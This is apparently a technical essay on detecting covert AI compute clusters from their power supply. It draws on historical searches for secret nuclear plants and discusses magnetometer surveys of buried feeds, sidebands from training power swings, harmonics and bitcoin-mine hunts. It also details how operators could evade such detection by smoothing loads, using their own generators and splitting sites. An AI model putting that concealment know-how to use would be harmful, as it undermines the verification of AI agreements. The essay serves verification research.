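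### The Urals, 1958

In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA employee who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, showed his colleague Henry Lowenhaupt a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. The photograph was of the room in Sverdlovsk where dispatchers ran the Urals power grid. A large board on the wall looked like a diagram of the region's power stations, substations and transmission lines. Lowenhaupt told the story in *The Decryption of a Picture*, a secret article that the CIA released in 1994.

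The CIA already knew where the main atomic sites were. A plutonium complex stood at Kyshtym, south of Sverdlovsk, and a gaseous diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, to the north. Near Nizhnyaya Tura, farther north, was a closed complex of unknown purpose. Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly more easily. The CIA wanted to know how much power each site used, because the output of a diffusion plant is proportional to its electricity consumption. The agency's economists tried to find out by estimating how much electricity the region generated and subtracting what ordinary customers used. Reeves tried to work out how much power flowed to each site. Senior officials doubted that either method would ever be reliable.

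The Soviet authorities treated the region's power system as a secret, censoring technical articles and keeping foreigners out of most of the area. The CIA's only serious descriptions of the whole network were two German military reports from 1944. In the photograph, tape covered the names and meters on the board, and somebody had cropped the edges. Reeves had never seen a Soviet control room and knew nobody in America or Britain who could explain the symbols.

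He began with a panel in the lower left corner. It was unusually long, which suggested many generators, and its lines were connected as in a trade journal's diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station, near Perm. Soviet publications had reported two 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to a "South Substation" for Sverdlovsk, where they met another line from the east, so he could identify the panel where these lines met. He then checked his reading of the symbols against two other power stations that a British delegation had visited in 1957, one with eight generators and one with five. The panels in the corresponding positions had eight and five dots.

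Completing the diagram and working out its implications took five more months. Reeves later recalled using 103 items from Soviet newspapers and journals, 4 reports from delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and about 25 photographs taken on the ground. The CIA also had pictures from camera balloons that had drifted across the Soviet Union. One showed that South Substation, whose position Reeves had not known to within 30 kilometres, was well south of Sverdlovsk. In another, the width of a cutting through the forest suggested that it held two 110-kilovolt lines.

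The atomic sites stood out on the board because they had large substations that no city needed. Reeves confirmed the supply to Verkh Neyvinsk by checking the published length of a power line. The technical press had mentioned 220-kilovolt lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, and a book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals gave the length of the first as 102 miles (164 kilometres). When he measured that distance along the railway, he reached Verkh Neyvinsk instead of Sverdlovsk. Another balloon photograph showed that the route bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. He concluded that the large power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed only to supply the two atomic sites.

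In April 1959 Reeves estimated that Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 percent, through seven lines at 110 kilovolts and three at 220. He estimated 150 megawatts for Kyshtym, give or take 30 percent, and up to 100 megawatts for Nizhnyaya Tura. In July a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, photographed Verkh Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura, but clouds hid Kyshtym. The substations looked much as he had expected. According to Lowenhaupt, detailed study of the photographs showed that the estimate for Verkh Neyvinsk was only about 10 percent too high, which implies a load of roughly 900 megawatts. That figure is also an estimate, though a better-informed one, because the photographs showed the equipment and not the current it carried.

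American photo interpreters later used similar reasoning to look for unlisted sites. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) describes two probable 110-kilovolt lines that disappeared under cloud near Arti, where maps showed no industry that would need them. The interpreters thought the power might serve some undisclosed purpose and marked the area for further study. They also searched for new industry that could explain the large generating capacity south of Sverdlovsk, but found none in the areas free of cloud. Many of the substations they identified served electric railways, so a power line with no obvious customer justified a closer look but was weak evidence of a secret plant.

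A magnetometer would have been useful in the Urals only to someone who could get close to the lines. If the ten lines to Verkh Neyvinsk carried equal currents, 900 megawatts would require about 360 amperes in each phase. By the author's calculation, a line with conductors 5 metres apart would produce about 63 nanotesla at a distance of 100 metres at that current. A person who passed all ten lines with a magnetometer and an electric field sensor could have worked out the flow in each. They would have needed the electric field sensor to tell which way the power was flowing, because one of the 220-kilovolt lines continued from Verkh Neyvinsk to South Substation. This might have given a better figure than Reeves's, but it would have required sending somebody into a closed area.

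The U-2 could not have made the same measurement. At its altitude of about 20 kilometres, the load current of one such line produces a field of 1.6 picotesla, and a net current of 3 percent produces about 5 picotesla in average damp earth. The interpreters put the region's total generating capacity at 6,500 megawatts, and all the other lines on that grid would have added to the reading. A camera was far more useful because the lines were overhead, so a photograph from above was enough to reveal a supply that censorship and distance had hidden.

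### Tarmiya, 1991

Iraq hid part of the power supply for its uranium enrichment underground. Its main enrichment method was electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses machines called calutrons to bend a beam of uranium ions in a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve, so a collector can catch it separately. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but by the 1980s Western experts overlooked the method because they thought it so unpromising. Davis and Kay (1992), who both took part in the inspections that the United Nations imposed after the 1991 Gulf War, point out in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the method suited Iraq, which had cheap electricity and a large hydroelectric capacity that was often idle. The idle capacity would also have made the CIA economists' method less useful, because Iraq could supply the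 plant without building new power stations.

The production plant was at Tarmiya, on the Tigris, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad. Its main building measured about 80 by 120 metres and had space for 70 large separators. Two buildings beside it contained about 130 transformers of 1 megawatt each. According to Davis and Kay, underground cables brought power to these transformers from a 175-megawatt substation on the site. A 30-kilovolt underground line supplied the site from a major substation several kilometres away.

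In the better-known version of this story, Tarmiya had "no visible electrical capacity", and inspectors discovered only later that a 30-kilovolt underground feed supplied it from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometres away. This version appears in *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. The report based its account largely on discussions with Kay. The Federation of American Scientists' page uses almost the same words, so it does not independently confirm the account.

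Both accounts include the buried 30-kilovolt feed, the most important detail here. The claim that nothing electrical was visible is less certain, because a 175-megawatt substation standing in the open on the site should have been hard to miss. It may have been indoors, or analysts may have failed to recognise it. The later account may also have confused the two substations.

Other precautions helped to hide the plant's purpose. Tarmiya had no air defences or rows of fences to attract attention, because the army had closed off the whole surrounding area. Iraq told the first inspectors that the site was a transformer factory. This would have explained some of the electrical equipment, but the inspectors did not believe it.

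The power feed played no part in the discovery of the plant at Tarmiya. During the war, American planners thought the site might produce missiles or centrifuges, a different kind of enrichment machine. After a plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, reconnaissance showed hundreds of people removing equipment. This convinced the Americans that the site was important, and they destroyed it in large air raids. After the war, observers saw trucks moving large round objects near Tarmiya and Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. A defector who said he had been an electrical engineer described a huge separation project. On 28 June 1991, inspectors chased and photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying parts of the separators, and Iraq soon admitted to the programme.

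The plant's power supply helped inspectors work out what the plant was for only once they were inside, and it did not help them find it. The first team had ruled out missiles and centrifuges, and the amount of power and the layout of the main building pointed to electromagnetic separation.

The next table gives the author's estimate of the feed's magnetic field, to help judge whether a magnetometer could have found the feed earlier. A load of 100 megawatts at 30 kilovolts needs about 1,925 amperes in each phase, so the line probably consisted of several sets of cables side by side. The estimate assumes the same cable layout and 1 percent net current as in the 50-megawatt example, but wet river soil with a resistivity of 10 ohm-metres. The table also includes a lower load of 15 megawatts because only 8 of the 70 separators were working when the war began.

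| Load and source of field | 10 m | 100 m | 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MW, balanced current of 289 A | 71 nT | 0.7 nT | 7 pT |
| 15 MW, net current of 2.9 A | 58 nT | 5.5 nT | 0.16 nT |
| 100 MW, balanced current of 1,925 A | 472 nT | 4.7 nT | 47 pT |
| 100 MW, net current of 19 A | 385 nT | 36 nT | 1.1 nT |

A helicopter flying 30 metres above the cable would have measured about 124 nanotesla from the net current at a load of 100 megawatts, and 19 nanotesla at 15 megawatts. Against a background of 10 nanotesla, the feed would have stood out within about 280 metres at the higher load, but only within 57 metres at the lower one. A reconnaissance aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometres would have encountered about 3 picotesla from a 5-kilometre feed at the higher load. An average British transmission line produces several times as much at that distance.

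Detecting the cable would therefore have required flying low or crossing the ground near its route. Iraq would hardly have allowed foreigners to do either before the war. Someone on a public road might have crossed the cable by chance if part of it lay outside the closed area, but the published accounts do not describe its route. Inspectors had the right to go there after the war, but the bombing had stopped the plant, so they would have needed a transmitter like Stolarczyk's to find the idle cable.

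The major substation would have been the best place to begin. Reeves had looked for substations that no city needed, and an analyst in Iraq could have looked for one that seemed to receive more power than its visible lines carried away. A ground team could then have circled that substation to find the buried cable. But substations near a capital city often supply ordinary customers through underground cables, so the team would probably have had to trace several cables.

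The iron in Tarmiya's separators was another magnetic clue. Davis and Kay describe a magnet that weighed over 50 tons, so 70 of them would have weighed about 3,500 tons. Such compact pieces of iron distort the Earth's field much less for their weight than Ganguly's steel rods, so the magnets would probably have been noticeable only within a few hundred metres. Any large factory with a steel frame distorts the field similarly.

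The magnets' own field was steady and very strong inside the machines, but little of it may have escaped. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the layout as two rows of separators, with iron plates joining the rows at both ends so that the magnetic flux runs around a closed loop.

### Natanz, 2025

The enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran was a known site when Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks on nuclear materials, had been inspecting it for about two decades. Natanz used centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. Most of them were in underground halls.

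The equipment that supplied those halls with electricity was much more exposed. Three days after the attack, Grossi's *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* reported that the attack had destroyed a substation, the main power supply building, the emergency supply, the back-up generators and the above-ground part of a pilot enrichment plant. The agency had no sign at that time of a direct attack on the underground hall, but Grossi warned that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges there. In an interview for the BBC's *Centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site likely destroyed, nuclear watchdog says* (2025), he said that they were probably "severely damaged if not destroyed altogether".

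The agency soon changed its account. On 20 June, Grossi (2025) said in *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* that ground-penetrating bombs appeared to have also struck the main underground hall on the first day. These statements therefore don't establish how much damage the power cut alone caused. They do show that the power supply was much easier to assess than the hall. The IAEA could list the destroyed electrical equipment within three days, but its view of what had happened underground changed over the next four.

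A satellite image was enough to find this supply, so a magnetometer would have added nothing. Later, a magnetometer beside the cables into the hall could have shown when Iran restored the power, even if inspectors could not go inside. But somebody would have had to place it there, and a replacement supply might have come by a different route or from an underground generator.

As Natanz shows, burying the machines achieves little if their power supply remains on the surface, where it marks the site and is easy to attack. Putting the transformers underground too, as at Lefdal, requires a larger cavern and adds to the heat that the cooling system has to remove. Back-up generators are harder to hide because they need fresh air and produce exhaust. A data center could do without them if its owner accepted that power cuts would interrupt the work.

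### Electrical loads of enrichment plants and AI clusters

The next table compares the loads of several enrichment plants with that of the 50-megawatt example. The figures for Oak Ridge, the American enrichment complex in Tennessee, and for Tomsk, in Siberia, come from Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods*, an article about the first U-2 flights over Soviet nuclear sites.

| Site | Method or use | Electrical load | Supply |
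|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, 1950s | Gaseous diffusion | About 2,000 MW | Not described |
| Verkh Neyvinsk, 1959 | Gaseous diffusion | About 900 MW | Ten overhead lines |
| Tomsk, 1957 | Gaseous diffusion | Perhaps 330 MW | 400 MW power station on site, plus grid |
| Tarmiya, as designed | Calutrons | At most 150–175 MW | Buried 30 kV feed |
| Natanz, 2025 | Centrifuges | Not published by the IAEA | Substation and generators on the surface |
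| Example AI site | Computing | 50 MW | Buried 33 kV feed |

The author inferred the figure for Tomsk from Lowenhaupt's statement that its diffusion plant was about one-sixth the size of Oak Ridge's. The figures for Tarmiya are the substation capacities given in the two accounts, so the real load would have been lower.

A 50-megawatt AI site uses little power compared with the diffusion plants. Reeves's margin of error for Verkh Neyvinsk was 150 megawatts, enough to power three such sites. Even for Kyshtym it was 45 megawatts. An analyst who subtracted known consumption from a region's total would almost certainly miss the AI site. The analyst might still notice the site at the end of its own power line. Reeves identified the complex at Nizhnyaya Tura, which used at most 100 megawatts, because it had a large substation where no city needed one.

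The largest AI data centers are more like the old diffusion plants. Companies are now building sites of around a gigawatt, slightly more than Verkh Neyvinsk used. At the ratio of chips to power implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Norwegian site, 900 megawatts would supply the equivalent of roughly 900,000 H100 chips. A state could hardly bring that much power to one place without several high-voltage lines or a large power station. Several smaller sites, each with a feed like Tarmiya's or weaker, would be much easier to hide.

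AI computers also use more power per square metre than Tarmiya's separators would have. Tarmiya's main building would have received about 14 kilowatts per square metre of floor if all the transformers beside it had worked at full capacity. A rack of recent AI processors can draw 120 kilowatts. If it needs 4 square metres, including its share of the aisles, the computer hall uses about 30 kilowatts per square metre. The 42 megawatts of computers in the 50-megawatt example would then fit into 1,400 square metres, about a seventh of the area of Tarmiya's main building. Cooling equipment and transformers would need more space.

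This density makes the cavern easier to hide, but the feed cable still has to carry the same current at a given voltage, however deep or compact the hall is. The higher density therefore strengthens the case for searching along the feed instead of looking for the hall.

Enrichment plants became harder to find by their electricity use when countries switched to centrifuges, which use only a few percent as much electricity as gaseous diffusion for the same amount of enrichment. Davis and Kay noted that even 1,000 centrifuges, enough to make material for several bombs a year, were relatively easy to conceal. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* likewise describes heat as a promising sign of large diffusion or calutron plants but a much weaker sign of centrifuge plants.

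AI chips also do more computing per unit of electricity with each generation. So far, developers have mostly used these gains to train larger models rather than to save power. A treaty that capped the size of training runs could change this, because a hidden site would only need to exceed the cap by a certain amount, and better chips would let it do so with a smaller power supply each year.

### What famous cases leave out

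Three cases chosen for their fame cannot show how often a power supply reveals a secret plant, because a site whose feed remained hidden would not appear in any of these accounts. Successful searches also make better stories than failed ones. Lowenhaupt was writing about a colleague he admired, and he said that analysts seldom get such clear confirmation of their work.

Less famous sites suggest that other clues were often more important than the power supply. Before the U-2 photographed Tomsk in August 1957, the CIA suspected an atomic plant there mainly because of scattered reports from people who had lived nearby. A German prisoner who had worked as a tailor remembered some 12,000 convicts arriving to build something in a fenced area, and his Russian supervisor had told him it would be an atomic energy plant. The agency also obtained a fur hat from a man who had recently lived in Tomsk,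 and its surface contained traces of slightly enriched uranium. Lowenhaupt aimed the flight at the place where the tailor had seen the convicts go to work, and the plant was there. Nobody had studied the electricity supply, though one informant had noticed black smoke from three tall chimneys in that direction, which may have belonged to the site's power station.

Iraq's second calutron plant, at Ash Sharqat, was a copy of Tarmiya. Once the Americans understood that Tarmiya was important, they made Ash Sharqat a target as well because its buildings were identical. Its power supply played no part in this.

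Only one of the three cases, Tarmiya, is relevant to the magnetic method, because it had a buried feed of the kind that a hidden data center might use. The lines in the Urals ran overhead, and the equipment at Natanz stood on the surface. Nobody tried to detect Tarmiya's feed while it carried current, so the plant's discovery does not show how well a magnetometer search would have worked.

The more limited conclusion that it makes sense to start a search at known substations does carry over, because it depends on how grids work and not on which cases became famous. In the Urals and at Tarmiya, the secret plant drew on an ordinary grid, and its supply could be traced back to lines or substations that the state had not hidden. At Tarmiya, the concealed part of the supply was only several kilometres long. Tomsk is the exception, because it had a power station beside the plant and most of its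 electricity could have travelled through short cables inside the fence.

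## Telling a compute load from other large loads

A searcher who follows an unexplained cable away from a substation knows only that something at the far end uses electricity. If the searcher can work out the voltage and the layout of the conductors, the strength of the magnetic field gives a rough idea of how much. To learn what the electricity is for, the searcher has to look at how the current changes from second to second and how far its waveform departs from a sine wave. Training a large AI model can produce a clear pattern in the second-to-second changes. The waveform is less useful for identifying computing, because power electronics of every kind affect it.

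### Chips that work in step

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains why training makes power swing. Each chip works on its own share of the data. All the chips then exchange their results, and none can start the next round until the exchange is complete. A chip draws close to its rated power while it computes and may draw little more than its idle power while it waits. Because tens of thousands of chips do this together, the whole site's demand rises and falls, from more than once a second to once every tens of seconds. In the power readings from a large training job, most of the energy in the swings lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz.

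According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100 chip's power draw drops by 80 percent within milliseconds when communication begins. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that the combined demand of 100,000 H100s that compute for 80 percent of each cycle would swing by 66.7 megawatts. Such an abrupt swing is a mixture of several frequencies, and the component that repeats once per cycle would have an amplitude of 24.9 megawatts.

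If the 50-megawatt example site held 51,000 H100s, the same figures would give a swing of 34 megawatts, or about two-thirds of its average demand. This is close to the maximum, because it assumes that every chip goes idle at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) bases its simulations on a drop of about 30 percent. Ordinary data centers, by contrast, have fairly constant demand, according to the US Department of Energy.

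### Oscillations on the grid

Grid operators worry about these swings because they can damage equipment. The swings range from tens of megawatts to more than 100, according to *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of power engineers. Below about 1 hertz, they can make distant groups of generators oscillate against each other. Between 1 and 2.5 hertz, they can do the same to neighbouring generators, and above 5 hertz they can twist a turbine's shaft until it wears out.

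NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, has warned of an even larger drop: a large data center's demand may fall by 300 megawatts within moments when a phase of training ends, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. In May 2026, NERC issued its most serious level of alert about computing loads (Cuthrell, 2026, *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*).

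Oscillations recorded in the field are harder to interpret than the theory suggests. Yazdanpanah (2025) lists swings of about 40 megawatts at a large load in Texas in July 2024, and a 23-hertz swing of about 50 megawatts from trough to peak that October. Cutting the facility's demand greatly reduced the 23-hertz oscillation, which convinced engineers that the facility was the source. But 23 hertz is far above the usual frequency of power swings from training. ESIG's *Large Load Disturbance Events* lists back-up power equipment as another possible cause of such oscillations, so a regular cycle on a feed does not prove that the site is training a model.

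Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, has had similar trouble. Shamseldein and colleagues describe a 14.7-hertz voltage oscillation on Dominion Energy's network that grew after nearby hydroelectric plants reduced their output, which weakened the local grid. ERCOT (2026), the Texas grid operator, also lists an event at 1 to 11 hertz on that network. Vanfretti (2026) analysed power swings at one of Dominion's data-center substations that appeared after a line outage and at first looked like grid instability. Longer records showed that the load was cycling. Engineers with instruments at the substation could mistake load cycling for grid instability, so a searcher with a single magnetometer would need days of recordings before drawing a conclusion.

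How well an oscillation can be measured also depends on the instrument. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that standard grid sensors are guaranteed to be accurate only for oscillations up to 2 or 5 hertz, depending on their class. These sensors average and filter the waveform, which can make a faster oscillation look weaker than it is. Devices that sample the raw waveform thousands of times a second avoid this problem. A magnetometer with a fast enough recorder also samples the raw waveform this way, so it could record both a one-second training cycle and the 23-hertz oscillation in Texas.

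### Sidebands at 49 and 51 hertz

A power swing once a second does not produce a magnetic field at 1 hertz outside the feed. The current still alternates at the power frequency, and the swing changes only the height of its peaks. If the height varies smoothly, the current is proportional to

(1 + m cos 2πFt) × cos 2πft

where f is the power frequency, F the frequency of the swing and m the size of the swing above and below the average, as a fraction of that average. Multiplying the two cosines gives the original current plus two weaker ones, called sidebands:

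cos 2πft + (m/2) cos 2π(f + F)t + (m/2) cos 2π(f − F)t

Suppose the power swings by 20 percent from trough to peak, once a second. The current then rises and falls by 10 percent around its average, so m is 0.1. On a 50-hertz grid the sidebands are at 49 and 51 hertz, and each is 5 percent as strong as the main field. An abrupt swing of the same size, with equal time at the high and low levels, raises each sideband to about 6.4 percent and adds weaker sidebands farther out.

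The next table applies the 5 percent to the example site's 33-kilovolt feed. The author calculated the values assuming that the net current rises and falls with the load.

| Field | 10 m | 100 m | 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced current, main field | 214 nT | 2.1 nT | 21 pT |
| Balanced current, each sideband | 11 nT | 0.11 nT | 1 pT |
| Net current, main field | 175 nT | 17 nT | 1.2 nT |
| Net current, each sideband | 8.7 nT | 0.87 nT | 60 pT |

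Long averaging helps less here than for the main field, because the training cycle is not perfectly regular. In the model Kimpson and colleagues use, the length of each cycle varies by about 10 percent, which spreads the energy of a 1-hertz swing over roughly 0.06 hertz. Recording for more than about 16 seconds therefore doesn't concentrate the signal any further. An ordinary fluxgate has noise of about 2.5 picotesla in a band that narrow. At a kilometre, the net current's sidebands are still well above this noise, but the balanced current's are not.

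The great advantage of sidebands is that most clutter lies outside them, at the power frequency itself. The loads that produce the clutter fluctuate too, but mostly at random, so only a small part of the clutter should lie exactly 1 hertz away. With 10 nanotesla of clutter, the net current's sidebands would stand out at a kilometre if less than about half a percent of the clutter lay in the same narrow bands. A searcher would have to measure that fraction at the search location.

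Sidebands could also help a team begin its search. The swing in demand continues up the supply line to the generators, so the overhead lines that serve the site have sidebands too. On a 132-kilovolt line carrying 500 amperes, 219 of them for the hidden site, the site's 20 percent swing would give each sideband about 2 percent of the strength of the line's main field. A hundred metres from a line with conductors 5 metres apart, each sideband would measure about 1.9 nanotesla, nearly 200 times a fluxgate's noise after one second of measurement. A team could drive from line to line, look for the same rhythm and follow it towards the site. In a meshed grid the swing would divide among several lines, and the team would have to follow the one with the strongest sidebands at each junction. We found no report of anyone trying this.

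Inside the hall, the swing does produce a field at 1 hertz itself, because the rectified current in the racks rises and falls with the load. This field is weak, so the feed is the better place to look for both the swing and the power draw. Suppose each 120-kilowatt rack receives 2,400 amperes at 50 volts through a pair of upright bars 2 metres long and 2 centimetres apart, with the current tapering off towards the far end. The 350 racks of the example site would together produce less than 2 picotesla at a kilometre even if all their fields pointed the same way, and a 20 percent swing would change this by about 0.3 picotesla.

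### Smoothing the swings

Data-center companies now have good reasons to remove these power swings, and their methods already work. Choukse and colleagues compare three of them. In the first, software gives the chips dummy calculations whenever their power use is about to drop. Their version, called Firefly, could hold a chip at its full rated power and slowed the real work by less than 5 percent, but it wasted electricity and tied up many ordinary processors. A fault in the dummy calculations could also crash the training job.

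The second method is a feature of Nvidia's GB200 chip, which can burn extra power to stay above a set floor. In a simulation based on real training data, setting the floor at 90 percent of the rated power increased energy use by 10.5 percent. That is the highest floor available, and brief peaks can exceed the rated power by 10 percent, so the chip's power can still swing by about 20 percent of its rating, as in the worked example. The swing at the site's feed would be smaller because the cooling system and other equipment in the racks draw steadier power. If chips account for 70 percent of the racks' power, and the racks for 42 of the site's 50 megawatts, the swing at the feed would be about 12 percent, and each sideband would be about 3 percent of the main field.

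The third method stores energy in the racks. Batteries or capacitors charge while the chips wait and discharge while they compute, which wastes much less electricity but costs more to install. *EasyRider* describes a rack power supply that spreads a sudden 80 percent drop over 30 seconds or more. If it behaves like a simple filter that settles within about 30 seconds, it weakens a one-second swing by a factor of roughly 60. The net current's sidebands at a kilometre would then fall from 60 picotesla to about 1.

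*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software alone completely removed the training pulses at a cluster of GB200 chips. The engineers chose a smoother that runs all the time. It can add nearly 800 watts of dummy work per chip, and it reduces this load when the real job needs the hardware. It lowered performance by less than 3 percent, and operators switch it on with a single setting.

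Rules may soon make such smoothing normal. Chatterjee reports that several North American grid operators, including those in Alberta and Texas, are proposing limits on the oscillations that large loads may cause. A site with its own generator has an even stronger reason to smooth its load. Shamseldein and colleagues warn that sustained fluctuations above 1 or 2 percent of a generator's rated power risk premature failure. For a site that uses most of its generator's output, staying within 2 percent would leave sidebands of about half a percent. A lack of sidebands is therefore no evidence that a site isn't training models, and sites with their own generators, which would be the hardest to find through the grid, are also the most likely to lack them.

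### Detecting training from a power record

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes power sensors at known AI sites as one layer of verification. Kimpson and colleagues asked how well a verifier could recognise training using only a meter on a facility's power supply. This is difficult because the rhythm of training's power draw drifts. Every round of training has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips overheat or lose part of their network connection.

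The detector divides the record into overlapping 16-second pieces and finds the frequencies in each. It then looks for the strongest continuous path across the pieces, with a penalty for each jump in frequency. Engineers first used this approach in passive sonar, where the hum of a ship's engine drifts in frequency in a similar way. A training run leaves a continuous path, while the modelled inference load, in which a finished AI model answers users' requests, leaves only scattered peaks because requests arrive and finish at irregular times.

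In five-minute simulated records, the detector recognised at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of inference loads. A simpler test for one fixed frequency found 98 percent of training runs when their rhythm was steady, but only 59 percent when it drifted by 0.1 hertz and 23 percent when it drifted by 0.4 hertz. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An operator could weaken the rhythm to hide it, for example with enough energy storage.

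A magnetometer could replace the meter if most of its reading comes from the feed. Ten metres from the example feed, the noise of an ordinary fluxgate at 20 readings a second is about 0.03 percent of the net current's field. Kimpson's group assumed meter noise of about 0.5 percent of the average reading and found that noise mattered only when it was much higher. At a kilometre, the fluxgate's noise rises to about 4 percent, and other people's loads add fluctuations that a meter on the supply would not record.

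All these detection rates come from simulations. The model of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference and did not check it against real power records. Their only real measurements came from a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, where the rhythm changed the power by 0.4 percent because one chip has no others to wait for. The A100's power controller also produced a cycle at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz, which is another cycle unrelated to training. These cycles should largely average out across thousands of chips with separate controllers.

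Some inference may look like training too. Kimpson's group mentions servers that only process incoming prompts, and large batches of work such as model evaluations, both of which can repeat the same steps in unison. Conversely, training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, spends much of its time generating text, so parts of it may draw power as irregularly as inference does.

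Grid disturbances offer another test, because many data centers switch to back-up supplies when the voltage dips briefly, and their demand vanishes from the grid. Shamseldein and colleagues describe a fault in July 2024 that removed about 1,500 megawatts of load in the eastern United States, much of it data centers. PJM, the region's grid operator, has since reported that nearly 4,000 megawatts of data-center load in Virginia disconnected in one event. A magnetometer left beside a feed would record the sudden loss of current, and a second sensor on the ordinary supply would record the dip that caused it. This test works even if the operator has smoothed the power swings from training. However, it identifies sensitive electronics with back-up power, not AI specifically, and a hidden site without back-up supplies might behave differently.

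### Harmonics from rectifiers

Rectifiers draw current in pulses instead of following the smooth rise and fall of the voltage. Any repeating waveform is a sum of sine waves at whole multiples of its basic frequency. If the positive and negative halves of each cycle have the same shape, only the odd multiples appear, so the pulses consist of a main current at 50 hertz plus harmonics at 150, 250, 350 hertz and so on.

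The main currents in the three phases are a third of a cycle apart and add up to zero. In that third of a cycle, the third harmonic completes exactly one cycle of its own, so the third harmonics in all three phases rise and fall together and add up in a shared neutral. If the third harmonic in each phase is 30 percent of the main current, the neutral carries 90 percent of one phase's main current, all of it at 150 hertz. The ninth and fifteenth harmonics also add up in the neutral.

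A common type of transformer keeps these harmonics off the high-voltage side. Its high-voltage windings form a triangle, called a delta, connected to three supply conductors and no neutral. The currents in those conductors must add up to zero. When the phases carry equal loads, their third-harmonic currents are equal and rise and fall together, so they can add up to zero in the conductors only if each is zero. The third harmonic therefore circulates inside the triangle. The fifth, seventh, eleventh and thirteenth harmonics pass through, as does a little of the third if the phases carry unequal loads.

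Bitcoin mines consist of thousands of small computers, each with a power supply connected to a single phase. Shamseldein and colleagues describe the mines' harmonics as mostly the third, ninth and fifteenth, and recommend a delta transformer to contain them. A searcher who could measure the low-voltage cables inside a building might recognise a mine from this pattern. With such a transformer, the most distinctive part of the pattern would be missing from the high-voltage feed.

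The harmonics that reach the feed are weak at a distance. If the fifth harmonic is 3 percent of the main current, its balanced part produces about 64 picotesla 100 metres from the example feed, which a fluxgate can resolve with one second of measurement. At a kilometre it produces 0.6 picotesla before absorption, and the skin depth at 250 hertz in average damp earth is about 320 metres. Modern server power supplies also shape their current to follow the voltage, which keeps the harmonics low. Large factories use rectifiers too, and some produce stronger harmonics than a well-designed data center. Harmonics could help rule out a load of mostly simple motors, but they can't distinguish AI chips from most other electronics.

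### The dispute over household sensors

A dispute in the United States shows how hard it is to trace harmonics to a source. Whisker Labs sells Ting, a plug-in household sensor that checks for signs of electrical faults that could start a fire and also measures voltage distortion. In December 2024, Bloomberg News compared readings from hundreds of thousands of these sensors with a map of data centers. More than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles of significant data-center activity.

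Utilities objected, including Commonwealth Edison, which supplies Chicago and said it strongly questioned the accuracy of Whisker Labs' claims and the assumptions behind them. There are good technical reasons for caution. A sensor in a socket measures the voltage after it has passed through the local network, where solar inverters, car chargers and the household's own appliances can all distort it. Data centers also tend to be near cities, where there are more sensors and more other sources of distortion.

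The distance is the larger problem for a search. A circle with a radius of 50 miles covers about 20,000 square kilometres, twice the area of the airborne survey estimated earlier. Even if data centers caused all the distortion, the sensors would have identified only the region. The mix of harmonics might help settle the argument over the cause. A strong third harmonic points to a nearby source, because delta transformers stop it from travelling far, whereas the fifth and seventh could come from a large load elsewhere on the network.

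Household sensors might identify AI training better by its regular swings in power demand than by harmonics. Large swings make the local voltage rise and fall slightly, and Shamseldein and colleagues compare AI data centers for this effect to electric arc furnaces, which are notorious for making lights flicker. If sensors in many homes recorded the same one-second voltage cycle, and the variation was strongest around one substation, that would be much more specific evidence than a general rise in distortion.

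### Searches for illicit bitcoin mines

Police and utilities already search for hidden computers that use a lot of electricity. In Malaysia, many bitcoin miners steal power by bypassing the meter. The energy ministry said in November 2025 that this theft had cost the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) since 2020, and that investigators had found it at 13,827 premises.

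Bloomberg News described the hunt the following month. Drones looked for unexpected heat from shops and empty houses, officers carried handheld sensors to check for unusual power use, and neighbours reported strange noises. Tenaga Nasional also uses meters at local substations to measure how much electricity enters a neighbourhood. If customers' meters add up to much less than that, somebody is probably stealing power. We found no breakdown of the 13,827 finds by method, so we can't tell from them whether drones or handheld sensors can find a mine by themselves. The substation meters can narrow the search to a few streets, leaving far fewer buildings to check with the other methods.

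Reuters reported in May 2025 that Kuwait's electricity ministry believed cryptocurrency miners were using about 100 houses in the Al-Wafrah area, some of which consumed up to 20 times as much power as a normal home. The ministry's estimate probably came from consumption records. After a police operation there, the area's electricity use fell by 55 percent. This is unusually good confirmation of the estimate, because it shows that the operation removed a load that had made up most of the area's demand.

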